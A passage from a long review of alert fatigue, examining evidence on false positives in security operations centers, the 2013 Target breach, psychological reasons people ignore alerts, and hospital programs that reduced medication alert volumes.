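| Detection and first analysis need a human | 18 | 0 | 2 |

Ten respondents also estimated how many of their alerts were legitimate. One said that one in every 100 alerts investigated was an actual threat, a precision of 1%, and another said 50 in 200, a precision of 25%.

The researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven centers, five of which were in the UK. They reached the interviewees through senior managers, so the sample was not random. The 99% in the paper's title comes from one interviewee, a lead analyst, who said his team knew that 99% of its alerts were false positives but "we still have to look at them." This was his estimate for his own center, and the paper gives no count of that center's alerts, so it is a mistake to cite the title as a measured rate for the industry.

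Other interviewees objected to the term "false positive" because it covers two kinds of alert. They call an alert a false alarm when no security-related event took place, and a benign trigger when the software correctly detects what its rule describes but the activity is harmless or the organization has accepted it. One analyst gave the example of a rule that detects outdated versions of Java with known weaknesses. The rule works, but it produces many alerts because many companies run a lot of old Java.

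The two problems need different remedies. A vendor can rewrite a rule that fires when nothing has happened. Rewriting won't help with the Java rule, because only the customer can update its software or decide to stop the alerts. Which problem an alert represents can depend on the rule's purpose. The furniture alert is a benign trigger if the rule was meant to detect the words "drop table", and a false alarm if it was meant to detect attacks.

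Neither kind of alert indicates an attack in progress, so both add to an analyst's workload in the same way. But a benign trigger can describe a real weakness that the organization has decided to accept, much as a drug interaction warning can describe a real but small risk. An analyst who closes such a security alert is making a judgment about risk that may be wrong.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the lead analyst's 99% were benign triggers, but their evidence is thin. It comes mainly from an incident responder at a different center, who said from experience that benign triggers were very common. Neither the responder nor the lead analyst gave counts.

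### Four years of alerts at one center

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. Their data cover 115.6 million alerts from April 2018 to July 2022, with a gap of a few months in 2020. The center received about 134,700 alerts a day before the gap and about 25,000 a day after it. By then it had also installed a system that automatically blocks some suspicious connections.

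The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the second period by cause. They define an attack attempt as an attack that failed to compromise a system or cause damage. They identified attempts from the connections that the new system blocked, after removing the harmless ones. The table's last column, added here and calculated from their figures, covers the alerts left for people after automatic blocking.

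| Cause | Alerts | Share of all alerts | Share of alerts left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% | 0% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% | 57% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% | 43% |

About one alert in 13,000 was true if only successful attacks count as real dangers, but at least 27% were true if attempts count too. A center could honestly report either figure, which is one reason published false positive rates are hard to compare. The low figure is closer to the analysts' experience, because the system had already blocked the attempts in the table. Nearly all of those attempts were scans, in which a program tries many addresses or ports in search of a way in.

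Identifying benign triggers took a lot of work. The researchers went through each type of alert with two of the center's analysts, because the center had not documented all the harmless causes. According to the slides from Yang and colleagues' talk, 38% of the benign triggers came from outside security testers. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

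The unknown alerts may include more benign triggers, failed attacks, false alarms or successful attacks that nobody noticed. They make up 43% of the alerts left for people, so the queue's true precision could be higher than the table suggests.

After automatic blocking, about 13,800 alerts a day remained. If all nine team members worked an eight-hour shift every day and did nothing but triage, they could spend 19 seconds on each alert. They could not investigate each one separately, but they can deal with many as a group, since one noisy event often sets off hundreds.

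A single attack accounts for almost all the true alerts. The researchers' slides list the alerts related to individual attacks, and three of those figures (1,101, 12 and 1) add up to the 1,114 in the table. The attack with 1,101 alerts began at 3:42 one morning in November 2021, when someone broke into a server through a database account that had no password. The break-in set off no alert, but the alerts started two minutes later, when the intruder began using the server to scan other machines. An average machine on this network set off 0.14 alerts in four hours, while this server set off 1,100. An analyst recognized the attack and cut the server off at 7:11.

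Staffing is at least as likely as fatigue to explain the three and a half hours before anyone responded. The center operates around the clock but has fewer people at night. In two decades of incident reports, attacks began throughout the week, slightly more often on Saturdays, but the center discovered the fewest on Sundays and the most on Mondays. Discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning.

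Even a team that investigated every alert would have missed four of the 11 successful attacks the center recorded during the four years, because those four set off no network alerts. The alerts' sensitivity was therefore 64% for known attacks, and any undiscovered attacks would lower that figure.

These data come from one center with an unusually open network, where researchers anywhere in the world can have a legitimate reason to connect. A company behind a strict firewall would probably see a different mix of alerts. The data also exclude alerts from software on individual machines, so the center's full workload was larger. The low share of successful attacks is still consistent with the base-rate arithmetic, since successful attacks are so rare.

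### How well analysts judge real alerts

Yang and colleagues recorded which alerts fired, but not how analysts judged each one. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested this with 12 full-time analysts at a center in the German-speaking part of Europe. In April 2025, each analyst had 30 minutes to work through six cases built from real alerts at that center, using the usual tools. For each case, they had to decide whether the alert pointed to a real security problem and explain why.

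| Case | Real problem? | Correct decisions, out of 12 | Also explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for weaknesses | No | 12 | 8 |
| Traffic from software developers | No | 11 | 1 |
| Infected machine contacting an attacker's server | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | No | 9 | 2 |
| Data sent again over unstable Wi-Fi | No | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script on a laptop or desktop | Yes | 10 | 4 |

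The analysts made the correct decision 60 times out of 72, or 83%. They also gave a correct explanation for 22 of those decisions by the researchers' overall count, though the results for each case add up to 23.

The 83% is less impressive because four of the six cases were harmless. An analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. At the supercomputing center, an analyst who did the same could be right well over 99% of the time and miss every successful attack. The results on the two real problems among the six cases are more useful. The analysts made 19 correct decisions out of 24, wrongly dismissed a real problem four times and left one decision unanswered.

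In both cases, security software had already blocked the connection or quarantined the file, which may explain some of the wrong dismissals. One of the weakest performers explained a decision by writing "action was prevented, it is OK." This analyst expressed high confidence and finished in 18 minutes, while everyone else used the full 30 minutes.

The paper is also inconsistent about the Windows case. The main text and the table of cases classify it as harmless, but a footnote classifies it as a true alarm because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, the number of correct decisions falls from 60 to 54.

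The explanations were weakest for the developer traffic. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed it, and some said it felt normal, but only one identified the firewall rule that accounted for it. Doctors in the simulation by van der Sijs and colleagues similarly handled drug alerts correctly for the wrong reasons. An analyst who dismisses traffic because it feels normal may also dismiss traffic from an intruder who imitates ordinary activity.

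The researchers set a demanding standard for explanations. They did not accept repeating the alert's name or writing that everything was normal. They acknowledge that some analysts may have understood a case but explained it badly. Several analysts complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was available in the logs or in the center's database of machines. Most also said they needed more than the roughly five minutes they had for each case.

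An earlier exercise by Kersten and colleagues had similar results. Four analysts each judged ten alerts, and together they got 36 of the 40 right. Three of the four mistakes were on alerts that deserved attention.

Neither exercise measured alert fatigue. Moosmann and colleagues' analysts spent half an hour on six cases, knew that researchers would check their answers, and could expect some of the alerts to be real. The exercise shows what they can do with a few minutes per alert, but not how they would judge the same alerts late in a shift, after hundreds of harmless ones.

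### Analysts who don't see false positives as a major problem

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers about the problems in their centers, and few considered false positives a major issue. The paper's introduction says that none did, but the detailed results say that 15 of the 18 did not, and the accompanying table implies that the exceptions were one analyst and two managers. Either way, the result conflicts with the usual account of analysts overwhelmed by false alerts.

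The interviewees' most common complaint was that they could not see enough of the network they were defending. Among those who answered the question, 71% of analysts and 60% of managers raised it. Five interviewees complained of too much threat intelligence, the feeds of information about new attacks that centers buy or collect. This comes from the detailed results; the introduction describes the excess information as alert data.

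People in these centers dealt with false positives by tuning, which means adjusting a rule after it produces a bad alert. One manager said he could eliminate false positives completely if asked, but only by missing some real attacks. He accepted false positives in order to catch those attacks, and people who have made that tradeoff may not list false positives among their problems.

Two differences between the studies may explain part of the disagreement. First, Kokulu and colleagues defined a false positive as legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious. Interviewees who consider an alert about an outdated Java version a correct detection would not count such alerts as false positives, even if they made up most of the queue. Second, only five of Kokulu's 18 interviewees worked in outsourced centers, compared with ten of Alahmadi's 21. An in-house team can ask a colleague about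 a strange connection and adjust the detection rule on its own.

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) presents these studies as two sides of a debate about whether gaps in detection or overly broad rules are the bigger problem for security centers. The supercomputing center had both problems. Most of its alerts with a known cause came from harmless activity or failed attacks, and more than a third of its known successful attacks raised no network alert.

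The evidence that most alerts are harmless is therefore stronger than the evidence that analysts everywhere suffer from them. A count of alerts supports the claim that most are harmless, though it comes from only one center. The evidence about analysts comes from small interview studies that disagree, and Alahmadi's survey, in which 12 of 20 people called the number of alerts overwhelming, is too small to resolve the disagreement.

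### The 2013 Target breach

Writers on alert fatigue often cite the theft of customer data from Target, the American retailer. According to *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, thieves broke into Target's network in November and December 2013, stole financial and personal information on as many as 110 million customers, and moved it to a server in Eastern Europe.

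According to Consumerist's *Senate Report* (2014), Senate staff concluded from public information that Target "failed to respond to multiple automated warnings" from its security software. Some warnings were about malware being installed, and others were about the route the thieves planned to use to take the data out. The Senate Commerce Committee was more cautious when it announced the staff's report, saying that Target had "possibly failed" to take several opportunities to prevent the theft.

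The best-known details of the Target breach come from journalism. Schneier's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* quotes a Bloomberg account that dates the alerts to November 30 and December 2, before the thieves began sending card data out of the network. Alahmadi and colleagues, retelling the published story, write that a team in Bangalore noticed an alert and passed it to Target's security center in Minneapolis, which did nothing. On paper, Target had enough security staff. Delaware Lawyer (2020) reports that it had set up a round-the-clock security operations center in 2008.

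Target's shareholders sued its directors and officers, and the board appointed a special committee to look into their claims. The committee investigated for 21 months, according to Target's *Memorandum of Law of the Special Litigation Committee* (2016), which asked the court to dismiss the case. The National Law Review reports that the committee interviewed 68 witnesses and produced a 91-page report. But the legal question was whether the directors and officers had breached their duties to the company, and answering it would not establish why an analyst in Minneapolis set an alert aside.

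If these accounts are accurate, the software detected the attack in time and people saw the alert, but the organization still failed to act. These accounts don't include enough information to blame fatigue, such as how many alerts the Minneapolis team was receiving, how many had been false, and whether the team's responses had declined.

Other explanations are just as plausible. Target had installed the detection software only months earlier, so the team may not have known how much to trust it. The alert also had to pass between two teams on different continents, and either could have misjudged it or assumed the other was handling it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest the team may have been skeptical of the alert, while Kokulu and colleagues write that the center failed to act "for unknown reasons." *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes an automated triage system, goes further and uses Target to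 illustrate the danger of overwhelming analysts with noise.

### Where the figures on ignored alerts come from

Most industry figures on ignored alerts come from surveys by companies that sell security software. These companies have an interest in showing that analysts can't cope without a better product. Stamus Networks, for example, uses a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, to argue that teams want fewer and more precise alerts, and then recommends its own detection software. The survey may be sound, but the company's summary includes only the results that support its sales argument.

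Research papers repeat such numbers, often at second hand. *CORTEX* cites Alahmadi's study and a 2022 report from Orca Security, a vendor, for its statement about extreme alert volumes. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) gives over 17,000 alerts a week for a typical large company, with more than 51% of them false positives, and adds that other studies put the share at 60% to 80%. The supercomputing center received about ten times as many alerts from its network monitoring alone. Centers differ so much in size, rules and what they count as one alert that a "typical" volume means little. The percentages also mean little unless it is clear whether the survey counted benign triggers and failed attacks as false.

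Many of these surveys also cover how staff feel. Yang and colleagues' slides cite one such survey, of 2,303 security staff, from a report by the research firm Forrester. In it, 51% felt their team was overwhelmed by alerts, and 55% were not entirely confident in their ability to prioritize and respond to them. Those answers may reflect real distress, but they don't measure how many alerts staff ignored.

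There are far fewer measurements of how often security analysts ignore alerts than of how often clinicians override them. One reason is that hospital ordering systems log every override, while an analyst who never opens an alert makes no decision for the software to log. Even a closed alert is ambiguous, because the analyst may have investigated it for ten minutes or closed it with 200 others in one click. Security centers also rarely share their internal data. Yang and colleagues counted alerts but didn't report how many the analysts opened, and Moosmann and colleagues measured judgment in an exercise where ignoring the queue was hardly possible.

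## Why people stop responding: low precision, high volume and repetition

Override logs and closed tickets record what people did with an alert, but rarely why. Experiments and a few hospital studies support four explanations, all of which people call alert fatigue. A nurse may decide that an alarm isn't worth checking because she has learned that the monitor's alarms are usually wrong (reasoned discounting). She may have more alarms than she can attend to (overload), or be so used to the sound that she barely notices it (habituation). Or she may check the patient but overlook a real problem because real problems are so rare.

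### Discounting an unreliable signal

Ignoring an alert can be a sound decision. Suppose missing a real danger does as much harm as 50 unnecessary checks. Checking is then worthwhile if more than one alert in 50 is real. Someone who followed this rule and knew only that an alert had fired would respond to every alert from a system with 3% precision and to none from a system with 1% precision.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their subjects responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected alarms to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. For example, someone who expects a quarter of the alarms to be real responds to about a quarter of them. The other 10% of subjects used an all-or-none strategy.

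Matching is hard to defend. When a quarter of the alarms are real, a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. A person who matches responds to a quarter of the real alarms and ignores three quarters of the false ones, so she is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). If missed dangers are serious enough to justify checking, she should check every alarm, and matching is again worse. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe matching as the extreme case of a general human tendency to spread choices around even when this lowers the total reward.

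A person who matches their response rate to the share of alerts that are true, and can't tell true alerts from false ones in advance, responds to the same share of both. At Michigan, where 12% of the sepsis alerts were true, this person would respond to about 100 of the 843 true alerts. If precision fell by half and the number of alerts stayed the same, there would be half as many true alerts and the person would respond to half as large a share of them, so they would catch a quarter as many. Clinicians can do better because they usually know things about the patient that the software doesn't take into account.

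Low precision can also slow people down. In a laboratory study, *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that people who had experienced repeated false alarms tended to respond more slowly to later ones.

People can discount alerts without being tired of them. One participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said of the hospital's ineffective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there."

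### Compliance and reliance

False alerts and missed dangers affect people differently. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance is taking no precautions when there is no alert. A nurse complies if she examines a patient because of a sepsis alert, and relies on the system if she skips an examination because there was no alert. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested the distinction. It also found that people did not make the best use of a warning system's information, whether or not that information was valid.

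People have reason to act on fewer alerts when many are false, and to put less trust in the absence of an alert when the system misses real dangers. The original sepsis model at Michigan gave clinicians good reason to do both, since 88% of its alerts were false and it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. But clinicians see every false alert, while they may never learn that the model failed to flag a patient who later fell ill. They could therefore come to ignore its alerts and still feel reassured when it raises none. Override rates would not reveal that misplaced reassurance, because they only measure how clinicians respond to alerts.

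Below some level of accuracy, people would do better without an alert system. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts this threshold at a reliability of about 0.75, citing Wickens and Dixon (2007) among others, and adds that people may keep depending on a system that falls below it. Researchers in this field usually define reliability as the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, which is very different from precision. The original sepsis model was above this threshold because it classified 80% of hospitalizations correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have scored 93%.

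The same source also expresses the threshold as a d′ of 1.35. d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures how well a detector separates dangerous cases from harmless ones, and it doesn't depend on the base rate. A detector that catches 75% of dangers and raises false alarms in 25% of harmless cases has a d′ of 1.35. By the standard formula, the original sepsis model had a d′ of only about 0.5 at Michigan, well below the threshold. d′ is the better guide for rare dangers, but it doesn't measure whether alerts will be worth answering. If the base rate is 2%, the detector in the example has a precision of 6%, even though it meets the threshold.

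### Overload from too many alerts

People who trust an alert system may still stop responding because they get more alerts than they can handle. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate this explanation from habituation. They studied 112 family practice clinicians at health centers in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and nearly 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as flu vaccines and cancer screening. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts.

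The researchers compared clinicians' acceptance rates with several features of their work. The table gives the results for reminders. A ratio of 0.70 means acceptance was 30% lower after adjusting for the other features.

| Difference between clinicians | Ratio of acceptance rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 | 0.60–0.82 |
| Share of repeated reminders five percentage points higher | 0.90 | 0.86–0.95 |
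| Patients have one more type of illness on average | 0.49 | 0.23–1.03 |
| 100 more visits a year | 1.01 | 1.00–1.02 |
| One more drug alert per visit | 1.91 | 1.39–2.64 |

About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Neither the number of visits nor the number of patients had a clear effect on acceptance. These annual totals are poor measures of overload, though, because a clinician with more visits may work more days, and the totals don't show how busy she was when a reminder appeared.

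The 30% figure is a relative change, so a 20% acceptance rate would fall to 14%. It comes from comparing clinicians who received different numbers of reminders on average, so it doesn't show that a doctor is 30% less likely to accept the second reminder in a visit than the first.

If extra reminders did cause the whole difference, adding more could reduce the total number clinicians accept. A clinician who went from three reminders per visit to four would see a third more reminders but be 30% less likely to accept each one, so she would accept about 7% fewer in total. The number accepted would peak at just under three reminders per visit, and the median clinician in the study received 3.2.

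Ignoring reminders could also cause clinicians to receive more of them. If a clinician ignores a reminder about an overdue vaccine, the software may well show it again at the patient's next visit. Clinicians who ignore more reminders would then also see more reminders and more repeats, even if overload had no effect.

Repeated alerts also make it hard to distinguish overload from discounting. Ancker and colleagues treated repeats as a sign that an alert was uninformative, because they couldn't review more than a million alerts by hand. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, and for drug alerts the figure was 99.9%. A doctor who has already decided that two drugs are safe together for a patient has little reason to reconsider when the same warning appears at the next prescription.

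The last row of the table contradicts a simple account of overload, in which any extra alert should reduce acceptance. The researchers suspected that a factor they hadn't measured, such as patients taking many medicines, explained the result. Acceptance of the drug alerts themselves was so low that it could hardly fall further, and neither the number of these alerts nor the share of repeats had a statistically significant effect on it after adjustment.

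Ancker and colleagues also summarize earlier evidence, which is mixed. In a randomized trial of public health messages sent to health workers by email, fax or text, each additional message per week lowered their odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. A review of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin found that inappropriate overrides were associated with only one factor, the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. But two other studies found no relationship between the number of alerts and the override rate, which is a crude measure of attention.

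### Nurses and bedside monitors

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or another vital sign crosses a limit. In *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they took longer to respond to an alarm when there had been more alarms that called for no action in the previous two hours.

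This is close to a direct observation of alert fatigue, but other explanations also fit. Bonafide and colleagues counted earlier alarms for the same patient, and if a child's sensor keeps slipping off, the nurse has good reason to expect the next alarm to be false too. A nurse may also respond more slowly because the busy hours that produce many alarms leave her less time to answer them. The researchers called the work exploratory and acknowledged that their sample was too small to adjust for several factors at once.

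*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* that the monitors sounded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 called for action, and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. That is about one alarm every three minutes of recorded care, with a precision of 0.4%. A nurse who hurried to every alarm would have made about 234 unnecessary trips for each necessary one.

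Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists time spent working, the severity of the patient's condition, the number of patients per nurse, and physical and mental fatigue among the factors that affected response times. The effect of severity suggests that nurses were choosing which alarms to answer quickly. The effect of staffing suggests that workload matters after all, at least when researchers measure it at the time of the alarm instead of over a year.

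### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. Unlike general tiredness, it is specific to the stimulus, so changing the stimulus can restore the response. Rest can also restore it, at least partly.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) looked for these signs in 15 people, scanning their brains for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. The participants saw pictures of 40 computer security warnings, four times each per day, and rated how severe each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed at each showing, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some new each day, to distinguish habituation from a general loss of attention.

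Activity in the brain's visual areas declined as the participants saw the same warning repeatedly within a day. Eye tracking showed that their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points during the three seconds each picture was visible on the first day, and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent the decline. For warnings that changed their appearance, the number of points fell about a third more slowly within a day and a fifth more slowly from day to day, judging by the reported coefficients.

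People who look less at a familiar picture of a warning may still heed the warning in real life, so the team ran a second experiment. In it, 102 students used an Android app store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Each weekday for three weeks, the students chose three apps from a new category to install and rank. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. All the students had passed a quiz on these four permissions, and they knew they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

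Students whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among students whose warnings changed appearance, refusals fell from 87% to 76%. Each additional unchanging warning reduced the odds of a refusal by only about 3%, but students saw an average of 71 warnings over the three weeks, enough to account for the fall to 55%.

Overload can't explain this result, because the students saw fewer than five warnings a day. Discounting could explain some of it. About two thirds of the warnings listed only harmless permissions, and nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so students may have learned that the warnings didn't signal real danger. But both groups had that experience, and the group with changing warnings still did 21 percentage points better at the end. This is good evidence that habituation caused part of the decline.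 The 11-point fall in the group with changing warnings could reflect discounting, slower habituation or boredom with the task.

Another 32 students dropped out early. The experiment was too short to show whether changing designs would keep their advantage for months or whether people would get used to the changes too. The evidence that refusals recovered after a day's rest is weak, because it reached statistical significance only on a one-sided test.

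The clearest experimental evidence on frequency comes from earlier work that Vance and colleagues summarize. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed its content. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A follow-up compared four levels of exposure and found that showing the dialog more often cut the share of people who noticed to a third. Both experiments took place in a single session, but *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern across a workweek and concluded that single sessions are a reasonable substitute for longer studies.

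The main evidence against habituation comes from the study of New York clinicians. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each to see whether acceptance started high and then fell. This happened only with a reminder about flu vaccines for people over 65, and the researchers thought acceptance fell because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. However, the clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year. If the new reminders looked like the old ones, the clinicians may have been habituated to them from the first day. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite did find that doctors gradually responded less to software prompts to recruit patients for a clinical trial, with the response rate falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

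### Missing rare dangers despite looking

Someone who does open an alert can still wrongly conclude that nothing is the matter. The relevant research is on visual search, where people look for a target, such as a knife in an X-rayed bag. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

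In this research, prevalence is the share of displays that contain a target. The equivalent for someone reviewing alerts is precision, the share of alerts that are true. A detector with low precision may therefore make reviewers worse at recognizing the true alerts they open.

Later studies found the same effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined much rarer targets, using millions of searches by people playing a game in which they looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice at recognizing the rarest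 items, so rarity itself may not account for the whole gap.

People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one, rather than because they become worse at telling targets from other objects. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people demanded rose by 1.8 standard deviations (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their ability to tell targets apart barely changed (0.13 standard deviations, −0.11 to 0.37). The 1.8 figure is probably too high, since smaller studies reported larger effects, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

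Demanding more evidence for something unlikely is reasonable up to a point. Suppose that when half of the displays contain a target, a searcher misses 7% of the targets and reports one in 7% of the displays without any. If only 1% of displays contain a target and she wants to make as few errors as possible, signal detection theory implies that she should report a target only when what she sees is at least 99 times as likely with a target present as without one. She would then miss 53% of the targets, more than Wolfe's subjects did. This strategy fails when a missed target is far worse than a false report, as it is with a bomb or a tumor. People seem to adjust to how common the target is without fully allowing for how bad a miss would be.

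They also have little control over the adjustment. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe writes that people can't simply tell themselves that a rare target is important. He suggests that about half of the cancers missed in breast screening may be missed because cancer is rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

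Feedback makes the effect stronger. People who learned after every display whether they had been right became more reluctant to report targets than people who got no feedback, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. A nurse who goes to the bed and finds the child well gets this feedback immediately. A security analyst who closes an alert often hears nothing more, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect for analysts. They could also understate it, because most of the experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of displays, while successful attacks made up about 0.01% of the alerts left for people at the supercomputing center.

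Some misses happen simply because people who have answered "no target" hundreds of times in a row do so again by reflex, and they can catch the mistake if they have a chance to correct their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. If this is right, lapses of attention cause part of the problem, as the word "fatigue" suggests, and the searcher's standard of evidence matters less than other researchers believe.

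The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce it, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more rare targets. It interrupted the usual searches with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also produced more false alarms.

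### What fewer alerts or more precise ones would change

The four explanations predict different effects from two changes to an alert system. A hospital could show fewer alerts with the same precision, for example by switching off half of them at random. Or it could show the same number with higher precision, by using a detector that catches more real dangers. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

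| Explanation | Fewer alerts, same precision | Same number, higher precision |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | People respond to the same share | People respond to a larger share |
| Overload | People respond to a larger share | Little change, unless true alerts are quicker to recognize |
| Habituation | Attention declines more slowly and has more time to recover | Attention still declines if the alerts look alike, though more of them have consequences |
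| Rare-target effect | People who look miss the same share of real dangers | People who look miss a smaller share |

A higher response rate doesn't always mean that people catch more dangers. Suppose a security analyst gets 100 alerts a day, five of them real, and has time to investigate 40, which she picks at random. On average, she finds two real dangers a day. If her employer switches off half of the alerts at random, she can investigate 40 of the remaining 50, and her response rate doubles from 40% to 80%. But only 2.5 of those 50 are real on average, so she still finds two. If a better detector instead raised the number of real dangers among the 100 alerts to ten, she would find four at the original 40% response rate.

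The results are different for an analyst who has plenty of time but investigates only the same percentage of alerts as are real. If she gets 100 alerts a day and five are real dangers, she investigates five and finds a real danger about once every four days. If half of the alerts are switched off at random, she finds one about every eight days. If ten of the 100 alerts are real, she investigates ten and finds about one real danger a day.

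Cutting alerts at random helps most if habituation is the main problem, because each remaining alert then gets more attention. But that gain has to make up for the real dangers that no longer raise an alert. Most changes alter both the number and the precision of alerts, so an improvement afterward rarely shows which explanation was correct. Vance and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only the appearance of the warnings, which kept their number and precision the same.

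## Reducing the number of alerts

The obvious remedy for alert fatigue is to show people fewer alerts. This works if people respond better to the alerts that remain, and if few of the removed alerts pointed to real dangers, but many projects report only how many alerts they removed. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts, 18 of which covered ways to reduce fatigue. Hospitals commonly removed alerts rated less severe in the drug database, or used patients' test results to decide which alerts to show.

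### Committees that review alerts

CaroMont Health in North Carolina and MetroHealth in Ohio each set up a team of doctors, pharmacists and software specialists to review their medication alerts. Saiyed, Davis and Kaelber (2019), in *Differences, Opportunities, and Strategies in Drug Alert Optimization*, report that CaroMont had 58 alerts per 100 drug orders before its changes and 51 afterward. MetroHealth had 38 per 100 after its changes, but the researchers had no full baseline for it.

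CaroMont's team looked for warnings about risks that someone had already considered. It turned off alerts about drug combinations within order sets, standard bundles of orders that the hospital's doctors and pharmacists have approved. It also turned off drug combination alerts for patients moving from one phase of care to the next, such as from before surgery to after it, because the earlier drugs usually stop then. The team also found that nearly every order for calcium gluconate or iron sucrose injections set off an alert, because the hospital's standard doses differed from those in the vendor's database.

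MetroHealth focused on dose alerts. It stopped warning about low doses, raised the threshold for high doses to 125% of the usual maximum, and adjusted the settings for the 22 drugs that caused the most trouble. According to the paper's text, dose alerts fell from 12% to about 3% of all alerts, but its table implies 9%. The 3% figure appears to be the number of dose alerts per 100 orders.

Clinicians still overrode more than 90% of medication alerts. Saiyed and colleagues expected clinicians to follow important alerts more often once the unimportant ones were gone, but did not evaluate whether the changes had affected the override rate.

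*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a program through which Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tried to involve more of its staff in reviewing alerts. The program asked doctors, nurses and pharmacists to adopt an alert and take it through a ten-step review. They read the alert's logic, checked how often clinicians accepted it, looked at a sample of cases, contacted the people who saw it most and reviewed the medical evidence. Volunteers earned points and prizes for their effect on the system.

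Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviewed 84 of its 419 alerts over two three-month rounds. According to the hospital's own news service (VUMC, 2022), it turned off ten, modified 42 and left 32 unchanged. Alerts had been firing 488,425 times a week, and the changes reduced that by more than 70,000, or about 15%.

At least 28,000 of the 71,227 removed firings must have been passive notices that nobody had to click past, because only 42,982 of the weekly firings were interruptive before the program. VUMC is therefore wrong to describe all the removed firings as interruptive. McCoy and colleagues compared firing rates before and after the program, and a fall in those rates doesn't show that people paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

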